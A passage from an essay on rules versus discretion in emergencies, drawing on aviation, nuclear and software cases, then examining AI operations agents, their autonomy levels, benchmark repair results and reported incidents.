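The captain told the co-pilot not to descend too fast, but was probably talking about airspeed rather than the rate of descent. The investigators found no sign that either pilot started a checklist as soon as they saw smoke. The recorders show no completed item from the air conditioning checklist, although the flight data would not have shown its first item.

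On this record, the pilots used their judgement rather than clinging to the rules. They decided that the smoke came from the air conditioning, and crews did not regard such smoke as an immediate danger. Preparing properly seemed safer than rushing to land overweight, at night, at an unfamiliar airport, with the meal service still under way. The pilots did not know that a fire was spreading above the ceiling, where the aircraft had no smoke detectors.

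Starting an emergency descent at the urgency call would not have saved the flight either. The Board calculated that even with a perfect descent, the aircraft would have reached the runway about 16 minutes after the first smell. By then, systems would have been failing for nearly three minutes, and the Board concluded that the pilots could not have kept control long enough to land.

The accident is stronger evidence against the procedure than for improvisation. The checklist for smoke of unknown origin usually took 20 to 30 minutes, and landing was its last item. A crew that began it at the first smell might still have been working through it when the aircraft crashed. Its first step, switching off cabin power, also stopped the fans that drew air away from the cockpit, so much of the air above the ceiling began to flow towards the pilots. The Board does not suggest that this changed the outcome.

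Swissair had also kept the separate checklist for air conditioning smoke after the manufacturer dropped it from its operating manual. The Transportation Safety Board of Canada's *SR 111 Investigation Report* explains that the airline wanted to spare crews the loss of electrical power when they were completely certain where the smoke was coming from. The investigators concluded that people cannot reliably identify the source of smoke by sight and smell. The crew therefore had to choose a checklist based on a judgment it could not make reliably.

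### US Airways 1549

On 15 January 2009, US Airways flight 1549 hit a flock of birds after leaving LaGuardia Airport in New York and lost almost all thrust in both engines. The captain landed on the Hudson River. All 155 people on board got out, five of them with serious injuries, according to the US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB, 2010).

The aircraft climbed no higher than about 3,060 feet. According to *Airbus SAS A320-214*, an account by the US aviation regulator, the FAA, the captain switched on the engine ignition and started the auxiliary power unit, a small extra engine that generates electricity, before taking over the flying and asking the first officer to get out the checklist for a failure of both engines. The crew ran out of time to finish the three-part checklist and never reached the item for starting the power unit.

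The captain had therefore taken a later step early, the kind of deviation called "anticipated" in the bookshop example. The FAA's *US Airways Flight 1549 Accident Board Findings* (2025) reproduces the NTSB's finding that this action improved the outcome. It kept the aircraft supplied with electricity, so the flight computers stayed in the mode that protects against a stall. The protection mattered because the captain, under heavy stress, had trouble holding the intended speed on the final approach and flew with the nose too high.

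This is good evidence that following a checklist strictly in order can be worse than departing from it. But the deviation was modest. The checklist already included the power unit, only too late for a failure at low altitude, and a new edition could move it to the top. The NTSB thought the crew would have been more likely to finish a checklist written for low altitude, and it asked regulators to require manufacturers to produce one (NTSB, 2010). It also wanted pilots to practise decision-making for such a failure, so both sides of the dispute can cite it in support.

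The choice of the river is harder to write into a checklist. The investigators judged that landing there, rather than trying for an airport, gave the people on board the best chance of surviving. Besides the captain's judgement, the NTSB's *Loss of Thrust in Both Engines After Encountering a Flock of Birds* credits the cabin crew, the closeness of the rescuers and the "fortuitous" fact that the aircraft carried equipment for long flights over water, though this flight did not require it.

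Both crews misunderstood their emergency. The Swissair pilots thought they had an air conditioning fault, and the US Airways pilots lost valuable time trying to restart engines that were beyond repair. But the risk of acting on a mistaken suspicion differed. Starting the power unit would have done little harm if the engines had recovered, whereas an immediate landing at Halifax looked dangerous if the smoke was harmless. In the formula for the double bind, D was tiny for the US Airways flight and large for the Swissair flight. Discretion is easiest to defend when a deviation would do little harm if the operator turned out to be wrong.

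### Are the famous rescues typical?

Flight 1549 is famous because it ended well, so a list of such rescues has the same selection problem as a list of accidents. If an improvised repair fails, investigators are likely to record it as a violation, and it won't appear on the list of rescues.

Supporters of discretion can reply by pointing to ordinary work. *Towards a Worker-Centered Framework for Categorizing Procedural Adaptations* (Ashraf, Peres and Sasangohar, 2026) reports a study of a petrochemical plant in the southern United States. Fourteen experienced operators wore cameras on their hard hats while transferring chemicals between storage tanks and rail cars or trucks. Three researchers then compared the videos with the written procedures, step by step. Of 1,422 steps, 32.9% differed from the text, but the operators completed every task. They did about 15% of the steps in a different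 order, did about 10% by a different method, and left out or added roughly 8%.

This suggests that deviation is common and not confined to heroes or offenders. Some of the deviations were extra safety checks. But the study recorded no failures, so it cannot show whether deviations make failure more or less likely. The researchers also could not reliably tell intentional deviations from slips on video, and they interviewed only four operators about their reasons, in a later phase. Filling a rail car under normal conditions is also very different from recovering a failed system.

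Pilots give similar answers about their own work. *Rethinking the Role of Non-Compliance in Complex Operational Systems* (Slater, Nomoto and Steen, 2025) cites a survey of 39 European airline pilots by Ankersø and Nielsen. In it, 43% said they had intentionally deviated from standard procedures occasionally or frequently in the past year, and nearly a third of those deviations were for safety. Of the pilots who deviated, 53%, or about nine people, said they had met situations in which strict compliance would have reduced safety margins, though they were judging their own decisions.

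Flight 1549 is still good evidence that one deviation worked, because the investigators could trace how starting the auxiliary power unit helped. The simulator studies at Halden are better evidence of how often deviations work.

### When danger starts to look normal

A deviation from procedure that works once is easier to repeat. The sociologist Diane Vaughan called this pattern the normalization of deviance in her 1996 study of the space shuttle Challenger, which broke apart in 1986, killing all seven crew members. Hot gas had damaged the rubber seals in the booster rockets on earlier flights, but the shuttle returned safely each time, and engineers and managers came to treat the damage as an acceptable risk. The seals failed on Challenger's final flight, which launched on an unusually cold morning.

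Dekker describes several causes of this drift. Rules written for the worst case seem excessive on most days. Savings in time and money are easy to measure, while the loss of safety is not. Each success also becomes the new baseline, so the next departure looks small. At the bookshop, the runbook might forbid promoting a standby that is more than 30 seconds behind. An engineer promotes one that is 40 seconds behind, no customer complains, and a year later the team accepts a lag of four minutes.

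A team's good record with a shortcut is weak evidence that the shortcut is safe. If it causes a serious failure once in every 200 uses, the chance of getting through 50 uses without one is 0.995⁵⁰, or about 78%, so most teams that used it 50 times would see no serious failure and conclude that it was safe.

Defenders of discretion can argue that stricter compliance would not have saved Challenger. In Vaughan's account, the people involved were largely following NASA's procedures for accepting risk, and the official standard drifted along with the practice. Defenders can also argue that prohibiting deviations discourages people from reporting them. In the survey of European pilots, crews had formally reported only about a third of the deviations they made for safety. An airline cannot tell a sensible adaptation from a bad habit if neither is reported. Slater and colleagues warn that, without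 such reporting, crews may gradually go from deviating for safety to deviating for convenience.

This answer is reasonable, but it requires supporters of discretion to accept a good deal of supervision. Secrecy does harm even when every deviation works. Steen and colleagues held focus groups with pilots at a European airline, its safety department and the national regulator. They found pilots relying on workarounds and personal playbooks, often exhausted, in a culture of secrecy and cynicism. The pilots' skill kept the flights running, but it also hid from everyone above them how badly the procedures fitted the work, so the airline may discover the problem only when a pilot is too tired to work around it.

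## The case for rules with a defined right to depart

If pilots hide their workarounds because the rules forbid them, an airline could keep the procedure as the default but write down who may depart from it, in what circumstances, and whom they must tell. A pilot who departs on those terms is still following the rules and has less reason to keep quiet, so managers find out where the procedure doesn't fit.

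Slater and colleagues take a similar view, rejecting unstructured autonomy but wanting organisations to train people for justified departures and to supervise them. In a survey of European pilots they cite, every respondent agreed that crews should be free to deviate when they judge it necessary for safety. US law already gives pilots and the companies that run nuclear reactors this kind of right.

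### Three views of emergency procedures

Massaiu builds on a classification by Roth and colleagues to describe three views of what nuclear emergency procedures are for. Two support strict compliance, and the third gives the crew a larger role.

| | Guidance for everything | Guidance that protects the core | Support for a knowledgeable crew |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the procedures provide | Detailed steps for every contingency | Steps that prevent core damage, perhaps with some delay | A systematic approach that the crew has to fit to the accident |
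| What the crew does | Reads the instruments and carries out the steps | Reads the instruments and carries out the steps | Works out what the steps are meant to achieve and whether they are achieving it |
| What to do if a crew acts on its own | Rewrite the procedures | Retrain the crew to follow them more closely | Train crews to decide well in that kind of situation |
| Main weakness | The detailed guidance sometimes runs out | Following the steps correctly takes more than rote | Some crews lack the engineering knowledge |

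Massaiu thinks the most realistic way to describe procedures in an emergency is as support for a knowledgeable crew. An accident at the Palo Verde plant in Arizona on 14 March 1993 shows why. A tube burst in one of the steam generators, which carry hot water from the reactor through thousands of thin tubes to boil a separate supply of water. The procedure relied on radiation alarms to identify this kind of leak, but the alarms were silent both times the crew reached the relevant step. The operators' training had stressed strict compliance, which reinforced their decision not to repeat the check.

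The crew still worked out what had happened. It chose to enter another procedure for restoring a safety function, which dealt with the loss of water and gave the crew a second chance at the diagnosis. By then the radiation signals had returned, and the crew brought the plant to a safe state. This was a modest departure, since the operators used their judgement only to decide which written procedure to follow.

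Departing from a procedure takes knowledge that strict compliance does little to develop. After Three Mile Island, the nuclear industry created the post of shift technical advisor, partly to give crews an independent opinion. Massaiu reports that in emergencies these advisors often end up helping the crew comply with the procedures instead. Training can address that problem, but a well-trained crew also needs to know whether it is allowed to depart from the procedure.

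### The rule for reactors

Until 1983, US regulations did not permit a nuclear plant to depart from its licence under any conditions. The technical specifications in each licence limit how the plant may run and require certain procedures. *Staff Requirements* (Chilk, 1982), a memorandum from the NRC's secretary, includes the agency's proposal for an exception, with an example from Three Mile Island. That plant had accumulators, tanks that use compressed nitrogen to push water into the reactor. During the accident the operators needed to shut them off to keep nitrogen out of the core, a need nobody had foreseen when the plant was licensed. The technical specifications prohibited shutting them off while the pressure was still high.

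The resulting rule is in title 10 of the Code of Federal Regulations, where its number is 50.54(x). The company that holds the licence may depart from a licence condition or technical specification if the case meets these conditions:

- **There is an emergency.** In its proposal, the NRC excluded cases where the company has time to get its licence amended.
- **Somebody has to act immediately to protect public health and safety.** The NRC's reporting guidelines include the plant's own staff in this.
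- **No permitted action that would protect people adequately, or equally well, is "immediately apparent".** The operators do not have to show that no such action existed, only that they could not readily see one.
- **The action is reasonable.**
- **A licensed senior operator, at least, approves it beforehand.** This requirement comes from the next paragraph, 50.54(y).

Under the Code of Federal Regulations' *Immediate notification requirements for operating nuclear power reactors*, a company that has departed from a technical specification must tell the NRC as soon as practical and always within an hour. The Code's *Licensee event report system* also requires a written report within 60 days, covering the causes of any errors, an assessment of the danger, earlier similar events and planned corrections.

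The NRC's proposal mentions a routine equipment test that falls due during an emergency. Suppose the test would stop a pump that is cooling the core, and the only other pump has failed. The senior operator can approve skipping the test, because stopping the pump would endanger the public and the crew sees no permitted way to avoid that danger. If the other pump works, the crew can switch to it and do the test on time, so the right to depart probably does not apply.

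The NRC decided not to require its own consent to departures. It feared that requiring consent would shift responsibility for safety from the company to the regulator, and perhaps to NRC staff at the plant who were not qualified to judge. It planned to review each departure later and to punish a company only if the action had been unreasonable in the circumstances.

One commissioner, Victor Gilinsky, wanted a senior operator to make the decision, because he understood that ordinary reactor operators were not trained in the reasons behind the technical specifications. The final rule requires at least a senior operator to make it. According to the NRC's draft guidance for plants, *Clarified Requirements When Licensees Depart From a License Condition or Technical Specification* (2008), the decision passes to more senior staff if they are available, and they need neither an operator's licence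 nor the senior operator's agreement. This undermines Gilinsky's reason for the requirement, since a manager may outrank the senior operator but know less about the limits.

The commissioners also admitted that the proposal gave little guidance on when a departure was allowed or how the NRC's staff would judge one. Some of this vagueness is unavoidable, because the people writing the rule could no more foresee every emergency than the people writing the procedures could. But it leaves operators guessing how others will later judge a decision they made in a hurry, which is much of what Dekker meant by a double bind. The simulator crew that searched its procedures for permission to switch off the heaters came from an American plant, where the rule had existed for about 30 years. The crew may not have needed the rule, since it covers departures from the licence and not from every step of an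 emergency procedure. Either way, having a legal right to depart did not make the crew confident enough to act.

The newest US rules for reactors, in the Code of Federal Regulations' *Facility licensee requirements*, keep the same right to depart from the licence and still require a licensed person to approve each departure. They let an automated control system refuse a change in power output, including one demanded by the electricity grid, if the change could threaten safe operation.

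### The rule for pilots

The equivalent rule for aviation is shorter. The Code of Federal Regulations' *Responsibility and authority of the pilot in command*, section 91.3 of title 14, has three parts:

- **Authority.** The pilot in command is directly responsible for operating the aircraft and has the final say over it.
- **Departure.** In an emergency in flight that requires immediate action, the pilot may deviate from any of the general operating and flight rules in that part of the code, but only as far as the emergency requires. A pilot with smoke in the cabin may descend without permission, for example, but may not ignore an unrelated rule because it is inconvenient.
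- **Report.** The pilot has to send a written report only if the head of the FAA asks for one.

The pilot does not need anyone's approval to deviate, and does not have to show that they saw no permitted alternative. According to the FAA's *Emergency Procedures* (2015), a pilot who departs from an air traffic clearance must tell the controllers as soon as possible and get a new one. The Code of Federal Regulations' *In-flight emergency* gives drone pilots the same right to deviate.

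Some of the difference between the rules for pilots and reactors makes sense, because a pilot may be alone and have seconds to decide, while a reactor has a crew. The difference in reporting is harder to justify, since a pilot can write a report after landing. Reactor companies must report every departure under their rule, including the successful ones, which accident statistics leave out. The FAA may never learn of a pilot's successful departure unless it already knows enough to ask for a report.

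Both rules also allow departures only from federal requirements, whereas most deviations in studies of ordinary work are from a company's own procedures. A company that wants its staff to have a similar right to depart from its procedures has to write one itself.

### Break-glass access

Many software companies give engineers a defined right to depart from the rules through break-glass access, named after the glass panel over a fire alarm. Engineers normally have only the permissions they need for routine work. In an emergency, an engineer can open a special account or ask for extra permissions, usually for a limited time. The system records every command and alerts other people immediately, and colleagues review the episode later.

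At the online bookshop, the engineer on duty might have permission to run only the commands in the runbook, which don't include copying the old primary's disk. With break-glass access, the engineer types a reason, gets full control of the server for an hour and copies the disk, while the head of security receives a message.

The two federal rules give people authority but not the means to use it. Break-glass access provides the means, but the company still has to define when an engineer may use it. Software can enforce the time limit and make the record, so neither depends on the engineer's memory or honesty. But the software cannot judge whether the emergency is real, so the control depends on how well people review the alerts. If the ordinary permissions are too narrow, engineers will use emergency access every week, and reviewers will stop paying attention. An emergency account is also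 useless if it depends on the login service that has crashed, so a careful team keeps the account separate from that service and tests it.

### Seawater at Fukushima

None of these arrangements fully settles what should happen when a superior orders the operator not to depart from the rules. The manager of Japan's Fukushima Daiichi nuclear plant faced this problem in March 2011, after an earthquake and tsunami knocked out the plant's power and the Unit 1 reactor lost its cooling.

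At about 17:12 on 11 March the manager, Masao Yoshida, told his staff to consider pumping water into the reactors with fire engines. The plant's accident plans did not include this method. Yoshida was free to improvise, but his organisation was not ready to carry out the idea. According to *Accident response at TEPCO's Fukushima Dai-ichi NPS*, part of the Japanese government's official inquiry, each emergency team had duties only for the situations that planners had assumed. The operations team was responsible for pipes inside the buildings, the firefighters for putting out fires and the recovery team for repairs, so nobody took on the job until about two in the morning. No employee of TEPCO, the company that owned the plant, could work the fire engine, so contractors had to. The inquiry also blamed the delay on a mistaken belief that an emergency cooling system was still running. Continuous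 pumping began at 05:46, more than 14 hours after the reactor lost its cooling.

Fresh water was limited, and around noon on 12 March Yoshida decided, with the approval of TEPCO's president, to use seawater when the fresh water ran out. TEPCO's *The Decision to Inject Seawater* acknowledges that seawater can leave a reactor inoperable. An afternoon explosion damaged the hoses, and seawater pumping did not begin until about 19:04.

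Twenty minutes later, TEPCO's liaison at the prime minister's office reported that the prime minister had not yet approved the seawater injection and wanted assurance that it would not restart the nuclear chain reaction. TEPCO's *Fukushima Daiichi Nuclear Power Station Unit Seawater Injection Timeline and Discontinuance* records that headquarters consulted the plant and decided to suspend the pumping, and that the liaison expected the pause to be short. Yoshida kept the water flowing. According to The Japan Times' *Disregard Tepco order boss told plant workers* (2011), he told workers to disregard the order he was about to give, then ordered them to stop pumping.

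Yoshida had good grounds for making the decision himself. TEPCO's emergency arrangements authorised the plant manager to plan and carry out emergency measures, with headquarters supplying people and equipment, though he also sought its approval on important matters. TEPCO later criticised its headquarters for putting an outside opinion ahead of the responsible manager's judgement, and said it needed to examine the chain of command.

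His reasoning was also sound. Stopping would have left an overheating reactor without water. Seawater would ruin a working reactor, but this one was probably ruined already, since the inquiry assumed that the meltdown was well advanced by 02:45 that morning. That also makes it hard to say how much difference his decision made.

The concealment is more troubling, because anyone who believed the order had been followed would have been planning for a reactor that was getting no water. If TEPCO's rules had given the plant manager the final say in an emergency, as US law does for pilots, Yoshida could have refused openly. The US rule for reactors might not have helped him, because it covers departures from a licence, not from a superior's orders. The NRC also interprets the rule as passing the decision to depart up the chain of command when senior people are available.

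### A decision model

Yoshida's case is famous, but an organisation writing a rule has to consider all its incidents. A simple model with invented numbers shows when the organisation should let operators depart from the procedure. Let q be the share of incidents that the procedure does not fit, and assume that following the procedure does no harm when it fits.

| Does the procedure fit? | What the operator does | How often, in such cases | Cost |
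|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | Follows it | 90% | 0 |
| Yes | Departs needlessly | 10% | 40 |
| No | Does not notice, and follows it | 30% | 100 |
| No | Notices, departs and succeeds | 42% | 0 |
| No | Notices, departs and fails | 28% | 150 |

The last two percentages come from assuming that the operator notices 70% of the misfits and then succeeds 60% of the time. A fixed procedure costs 100 in every incident it doesn't fit, so its average cost is 100q. With discretion, the average cost is

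(1 − q)(0.10 × 40) + q(0.30 × 100 + 0.28 × 150) = 4(1 − q) + 72q = 4 + 68q.

Discretion leads to smaller losses if 4 + 68q < 100q, or q > 4/32 = 12.5%, so more than one incident in eight has to fall outside the procedure. If only one in ten does, the needless departures in the other nine lose more than the good departures save.

The result changes greatly if operators can undo what they did, for instance because they copied a disk before changing it. A needless departure then costs only a little time, say 5 instead of 40. After a failed departure, the operator reverses it and goes back to the procedure, which costs 5 + 100 = 105 instead of 150. The average cost of discretion becomes

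(1 − q)(0.10 × 5) + q(0.30 × 100 + 0.28 × 105) = 0.5 + 58.9q,

which is less than 100q once q exceeds 0.5/41.1, or about 1.2%. Most of this improvement comes from making needless departures cheap, which lowers the threshold to about 1.8% on its own. Making failed departures cheaper, without the other change, lowers it only to about 9%.

A defined right to depart is meant to help operators depart from the procedure when it doesn't fit the incident and follow it when it does. In the earlier example of actions that nobody can undo, suppose that operators now need a senior colleague's approval to depart. This halves needless departures to 5%, but it also makes operators hesitate, so they act on only 60% of the misfits. The average loss is 2(1 − q) + 76q. With these numbers, the fixed procedure has the lowest average loss if q is below about 8%, full discretion if q is above a third, and required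 approval in between.

These results depend heavily on how often departures succeed. If the operator's success rate falls from 60% to 50%, the original threshold rises from 12.5% to almost 19%. If the success rate is a third or lower, discretion is never worthwhile, because a departure then costs at least 100 on average, as much as following the wrong procedure.

The model treats the percentages as independent and constant, but an operator who is quick to suspect a misfit will probably also depart needlessly more often, and repeated success may make people careless. Automation may do better than the model suggests, because it is faster and because the loss may be much less than 100 when a fixed program recognises trouble and stops. An average can also hide a rare catastrophe that the organisation would not survive. In practice, q may be the hardest number to find, because managers cannot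 count the incidents that their procedures failed to fit unless somebody reports them. This is another reason to require a report of every departure.

### Better information and different aims

In the model, the operator and the organisation also want the same thing. In 1984 the economist Bengt Holmström published a theory of delegation for cases where they do not. A principal decides which actions an agent may choose from, and the agent knows more about the situation but has somewhat different aims. Discretion is worth more to the principal when the agent knows much more than the principal does, and less when their aims are far apart.

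Suppose the bookshop's primary server often drops out and comes back by itself. The best wait before failing over is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 60 minutes, and only the engineer on duty can tell what it is each time. But a failover means a night of rebuilding the old server, so the engineer always prefers to wait 12 minutes longer than the manager would want. If the harm from a bad decision is the square of the error in minutes, the manager can compare three rules.

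| Rule | Average cost |
|---|---|
| Always wait 30 minutes | 60²/12 = 300 |
| The engineer decides | 12² = 144 |
| The engineer decides, but waits no more than 48 minutes | 0.6 × 144 + 0.4 × 48 = 105.6 |

The limit makes no difference in the 60% of incidents where the best wait is under 36 minutes, because the engineer wants to wait less than 48 minutes anyway. In the other 40%, the engineer has to stop waiting at 48 minutes. That is too late in some of these incidents and too early in others, but never by more than 12 minutes, and their average squared error is 48. So the manager does better with limited discretion than with either a fixed rule or complete freedom.

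If the engineer wanted to wait 20 minutes too long, complete freedom would produce a loss of 400, which is worse than the fixed rule. The fixed rule would also be better if the best wait were never more than 20 minutes, because the engineer's extra knowledge would then help little. Always waiting ten minutes would produce a loss of only 33, compared with 144 for letting the engineer decide.

At Fukushima, the superiors were the ones with an additional aim, although people usually associate Holmström's theory with a subordinate whose motives are doubtful. Yoshida and headquarters both wanted to cool the reactor, but headquarters knew less about it than he did and was also trying to protect its relations with the prime minister's office. A rule that gives the decision to the most senior person available would have given it to the people with less information and more reasons to stop the cooling.

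## The case for giving the discretion to AI agents

Holmström's theory favours giving discretion to the better-informed party, which in a large software failure may be a program. A language model can read thousands of lines of logs before an engineer finishes the first page. It can also form a plan that nobody wrote beforehand, which earlier recovery programs could not do. Supporters of AI operations agents conclude that automation no longer has to follow a fixed sequence, so organisations can have both a program's speed and a person's flexibility.

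### How an agent forms a plan

An agent receives the alert as text, with a list of tools it may use, such as a log search or a command that restarts a server. The language model chooses a tool, ordinary software runs it and returns the result, and the model then chooses the next tool. The agent therefore chooses its steps during the incident. In *SREGym*, Clark, Su and colleagues (2026) found that agents ran about 19 to 28 commands that only inspected the system before first changing anything.

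After the missed heartbeats at the online bookshop, an agent could load the shop's website, see that orders were still going through, and leave the primary alone. It could notice last year's price on the test order, or copy the old primary's disk before wiping it. Nobody would have to write those steps in advance. But the agent would know that the power was coming back in two minutes only if the data centre staff posted this somewhere it could read.

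In terms of Ashby's law, an agent has a greater variety of responses than a fixed program. Ten permitted actions can form 10 + 10² + 10³ = 1,110 different sequences of up to three steps, if actions can be repeated. A fixed program can run only the sequences that somebody wrote, while an agent can put together any of the 1,110. The agent still cannot fix a fault that needs an eleventh action, so the bookshop's missing orders are lost if the owners never gave it a command for copying disks.

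### Google's argument

Papapanagiotou and colleagues at Google make the fullest case for giving this discretion to AI agents. They argue that fixed automation can no longer fully cope with the complexity of Google's services, and that people cannot keep up with the rate of change. Organisations that use AI to write code are aiming to produce up to four times as much code.

Rollback works well when releases are infrequent. But suppose 40 changes have gone out since the last version known to work, and one is faulty while two others closed security holes. Rolling back removes the fault but reopens the holes. Papapanagiotou and colleagues would rather switch off only the faulty feature, or have an AI system write and release a small correction. A fixed procedure cannot contain a correction to code that was written after it.

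They describe five levels of autonomy, which differ in what a person still does.

| Level | Investigates | Approves the repair | Carries it out | Resolves unfamiliar incidents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| L0, manual | Person | Person | Person | Person |
| L1, assisted | Agent | Person | Person | Person |
| L2, partial | Agent | Person | Agent | Person |
| L3, high | Agent | Agent, for well-defined cases | Agent | Person |
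| L4, full | Agent | Agent | Agent | Agent |

Only L4 agents handle unfamiliar cases without a person. An L3 agent can act without approval, but only in situations that engineers have specified, and people still deal with anything new that takes several steps to resolve. An L4 agent plans its own actions, watches their effect, tries something else if they fail, reverses them if they do harm, and continues until the system is stable.

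Google's mitigation agent, AI Operator, has not reached that level. When an alert arrives, it runs several investigations in parallel, guided by examples of how experts investigated similar incidents. It then picks a repair, such as moving traffic away from a failing site, and a separate system checks whether the action is safe. An engineer has to approve the repair in critical operations (L2), but AI Operator acts without approval in minor incidents (L3). After the repair, it waits for a set time and, if the alert hasn't cleared, investigates again and looks for another repair. If it cannot find the cause, or the case falls outside its limits, it calls an engineer and hands over its notes.

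AI Operator has run in thousands of incidents, but Papapanagiotou and colleagues give no success rate for its repairs. The improvements they report come from tools that only help a person investigate. One suggests a likely cause to the engineer on duty, and in a controlled comparison it cut the average time to mitigate an incident by 10%. Another assembles the relevant charts, and they credit it with cutting that time by about 44% in the incidents it supports.

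Google's practice is also more cautious than the argument for giving agents discretion. Papapanagiotou and colleagues want agents to handle routine, predictable incidents so that engineers can concentrate on new and complex ones. But the ability to deviate from a fixed procedure is most valuable in new and complex incidents, which they leave to engineers for now.

### Scoring agents against human responders

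An agent at Google moves up a level by matching what people did. Software reconstructs each past incident from chat messages, notes and typed commands. When an engineer declares an incident mitigated, the software suggests a precise description of the repair, and the engineer accepts, corrects or rejects it. Descriptions that experts have verified become the "Golden" data. Google tests its agents on recent incidents every night.

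The final repair is marked strictly. If the engineer returned a particular program to a particular version, the agent has to name both the program and the version, and "roll back" alone counts as wrong. A second language model grades the investigation that led to the repair.

Google measures the repairs by precision and recall. If an agent proposes a repair in 60 of 100 incidents and 54 of those repairs match what the engineers did, its precision is 54/60, or 90%, and its recall is 54/100, or 54%. Precision matters more for an agent that acts without approval, because a wrong repair may add a second incident to the first, while doing nothing leaves the incident to a person.

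This is a much better test than asking engineers whether they like the agent's suggestions. But it treats the human repair as the right answer, so an agent that found a quicker or safer one would score lower. The test also cannot easily justify the step to L4. To show with 95% confidence that an agent gets fewer than one repair in 100 wrong, Google would need about 300 correct repairs in a row, since 0.99²⁹⁹ is just under 5%. Collecting that many would take almost six years for a fault that occurs once a week, and would be impossible for one that has never occurred. Researchers can get around this by deliberately creating unusual faults in a test system.

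### Repairs in test systems

Many tests of AI operations agents ask only for a diagnosis. Two earlier benchmarks, AIOpsLab and ITBench, also broke a running system and asked the agent to fix it, but some of their problems were too easy. According to Clark and colleagues, a simple loop that keeps restarting components can pass 8 of ITBench's 18 repair problems without fixing the defect, so a fixed automated procedure would have done as well as an agent on those problems.

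SREGym, a benchmark that Clark and colleagues first published in May 2026, has 90 problems. They took 34 from AIOpsLab and ITBench, wrote 43 new ones with similar faults, and added 13 with kinds of fault that the older benchmarks lacked, such as failing disks. Each agent attempted each problem three times, with and without "noise" (small disturbances unrelated to the fault). Stratus is a research agent built for incidents, and Claude Code and Codex are coding agents from Anthropic and OpenAI. The table gives the share of runs in which the agent repaired the system.

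| Agent and model | All 90 problems | All 90, with noise | 34 older problems | 13 problems of new kinds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stratus, Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 78.5% | 61.1% | 83.3% | 59.0% |
| Claude Code, Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 75.6% | 76.3% | 71.6% | 74.4% |
| Codex, GPT-5.4 | 63.7% | 61.9% | 66.7% | 41.0% |
| Stratus, Kimi K2.5 | 40.4% | 41.9% | 46.1% | 12.8% |

The best of these results are impressive for automation facing faults that nobody described to it. Three of the four combinations did worse on the new kinds of fault, but Claude Code did not. That column is based on only 39 runs per agent, so a difference of a few points means little. The software around the model also matters a great deal. Stratus and Claude Code used the same version of Claude, but noise lowered the score of only one of them, by 17 points.

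After a wrong diagnosis, agents still repaired the system in 22% to 62% of runs, depending on the agent. In the runs without noise, about 30% of the successful repairs by Stratus with Claude Sonnet 4.6 followed a wrong diagnosis. Sometimes the agent identified a symptom and applied a usual remedy. At other times it detected that the fault remained and tried again. Stratus can undo a failed attempt, and it averaged 3.8 attempts after a wrong diagnosis, compared with 1.9 after a right one.

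An agent can repair a failure without being able to explain it. Clark and colleagues set a hotel booking system to give up on each internal call after 50 milliseconds and retry it up to 30 times, then sent it 3,000 requests a second. A brief shortage of processing power made the calls time out together. The retries, potentially 90,000 a second, then kept the system overloaded after the shortage had passed. In failures of this type, agents usually found the bad setting but never worked out how it combined with the limited capacity. Some of them still fixed the problem by correcting the setting and restarting the services.

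Trial and error is reasonable when a failed attempt does no harm. SREGym grades the system's final state, so a run can pass after several bad guesses. At the bookshop, one bad guess could wipe the disk that holds the missing orders.

When agents failed, they tended to take the first plausible abnormality as the cause and stop looking. In one problem, the website's front end lacked a required setting. Neither Stratus nor Claude Code examined the front end in any run, because Stratus had found another component with little memory and Claude Code had found something odd in the monitoring tools. In the problem with the failing disk, databases crashed with input/output errors, which should make an engineer suspect the hardware. But in all nine runs without noise, three for each of three agents, the agents blamed the application instead of the disk.

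Clark and colleagues write that a human engineer could pursue several hypotheses at once, but they don't report any engineers attempting the same problems, and the Swissair crew also settled on a familiar explanation for the smoke. SREGym compares agents only with one another, so it can't show whether they repair systems better or worse than people do.

Stronger models have appeared since, though much of the published testing covers only diagnosis. Edge Delta, a software vendor, ranks models from as late as October 2026 on its *RCA Bench*. GPT-6 Astra and Gemini 4 Argon both have perfect scores, compared with 84.5% for GPT-5.4. These scores show real progress, but the test is fairly easy. GPT-5.5 scores 91.7% on it but only 46% on ITBench-AA, a diagnosis test based on recorded incidents (Artificial Analysis, May 2026). In the undated results of Traversal's *ORCA-Bench*, which has 1,079 incidents,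 even the best models found the true cause only 25% of the time. A perfect score on one diagnosis test is therefore weak evidence of how often the same model would repair a failing disk.

### Claude in Anthropic's own incidents

Real incidents are messier than benchmark problems. In *Can Claude Fix Itself?*, a conference talk in London in March 2026, Alex Palcuie described how Anthropic's reliability engineers use Claude when Claude itself breaks down. Palcuie said that Claude can't fix itself, at least for now. This negative answer is more credible than most of what vendors publish because Palcuie works for the company that sells the model.

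Claude was very good at gathering evidence. On New Year's Eve, some requests to one of Anthropic's models began to fail, and Palcuie asked Claude to look. It found a crash in the code that processes images, then noticed that the failing requests it examined each contained exactly 22 images. About 200 accounts were sending such requests. They belonged to a group of roughly 4,000 accounts created in the same period, most of them still unused. Claude concluded that this was fraud. Palcuie would have filed the crash as an ordinary bug and not called the abuse team.

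Claude was much worse at identifying causes. Anthropic's servers keep intermediate results in a cache so that they don't have to reprocess a whole conversation for every new word. If they lose the cache, they suddenly have far more work, and the graph shows requests roughly doubling just as errors appear. Every time, Claude read this as a rise in demand and recommended more servers, when the engineers needed to repair the cache. Palcuie corrected it six or seven times. A written note can fix that mistake, but Palcuie expected Claude to confuse correlation with causation in 99 other situations that had no note. New engineers were likely to believe Claude's mistaken explanations.

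Palcuie spoke before most of the models on Edge Delta's list existed, and a later report suggests that agents can now avoid this kind of error at least some of the time. *How We Learned to Trust an AI Agent to Triage Production Incidents* (Somarouthu, 2026) describes an Amazon agent that investigates failures in Kiro, Amazon's AI coding product. One alarm looked like a shortage of capacity across an entire model. The agent matched every error to the server group that had handled the request and found that 96.5% of the errors came from two groups. This pattern pointed to uneven limits between the groups and exposed a hidden bug. Somarouthu works on Kiro and chose the example, so it shows that an agent can get such a case right but not how often agents do.

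Microsoft reported a much larger number in April 2026, saying that its Azure SRE Agent had autonomously handled more than 35,000 of the company's own incidents in nine months. According to FORSMILE's *Microsoftの運用AI「Azure SRE Agent」* (2026), Microsoft did not define "autonomously", so the count may include incidents in which the agent only investigated and suggested a repair. A month earlier, Microsoft had used the same figure for incidents "mitigated" and said the agent had saved engineers 20,000 hours, which it raised to 50,000 in April. Microsoft also said that one service's recovery time had fallen from an average of 40.5 hours to three minutes, but did not say whether the incidents were comparable.

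### The Cost Explorer outage

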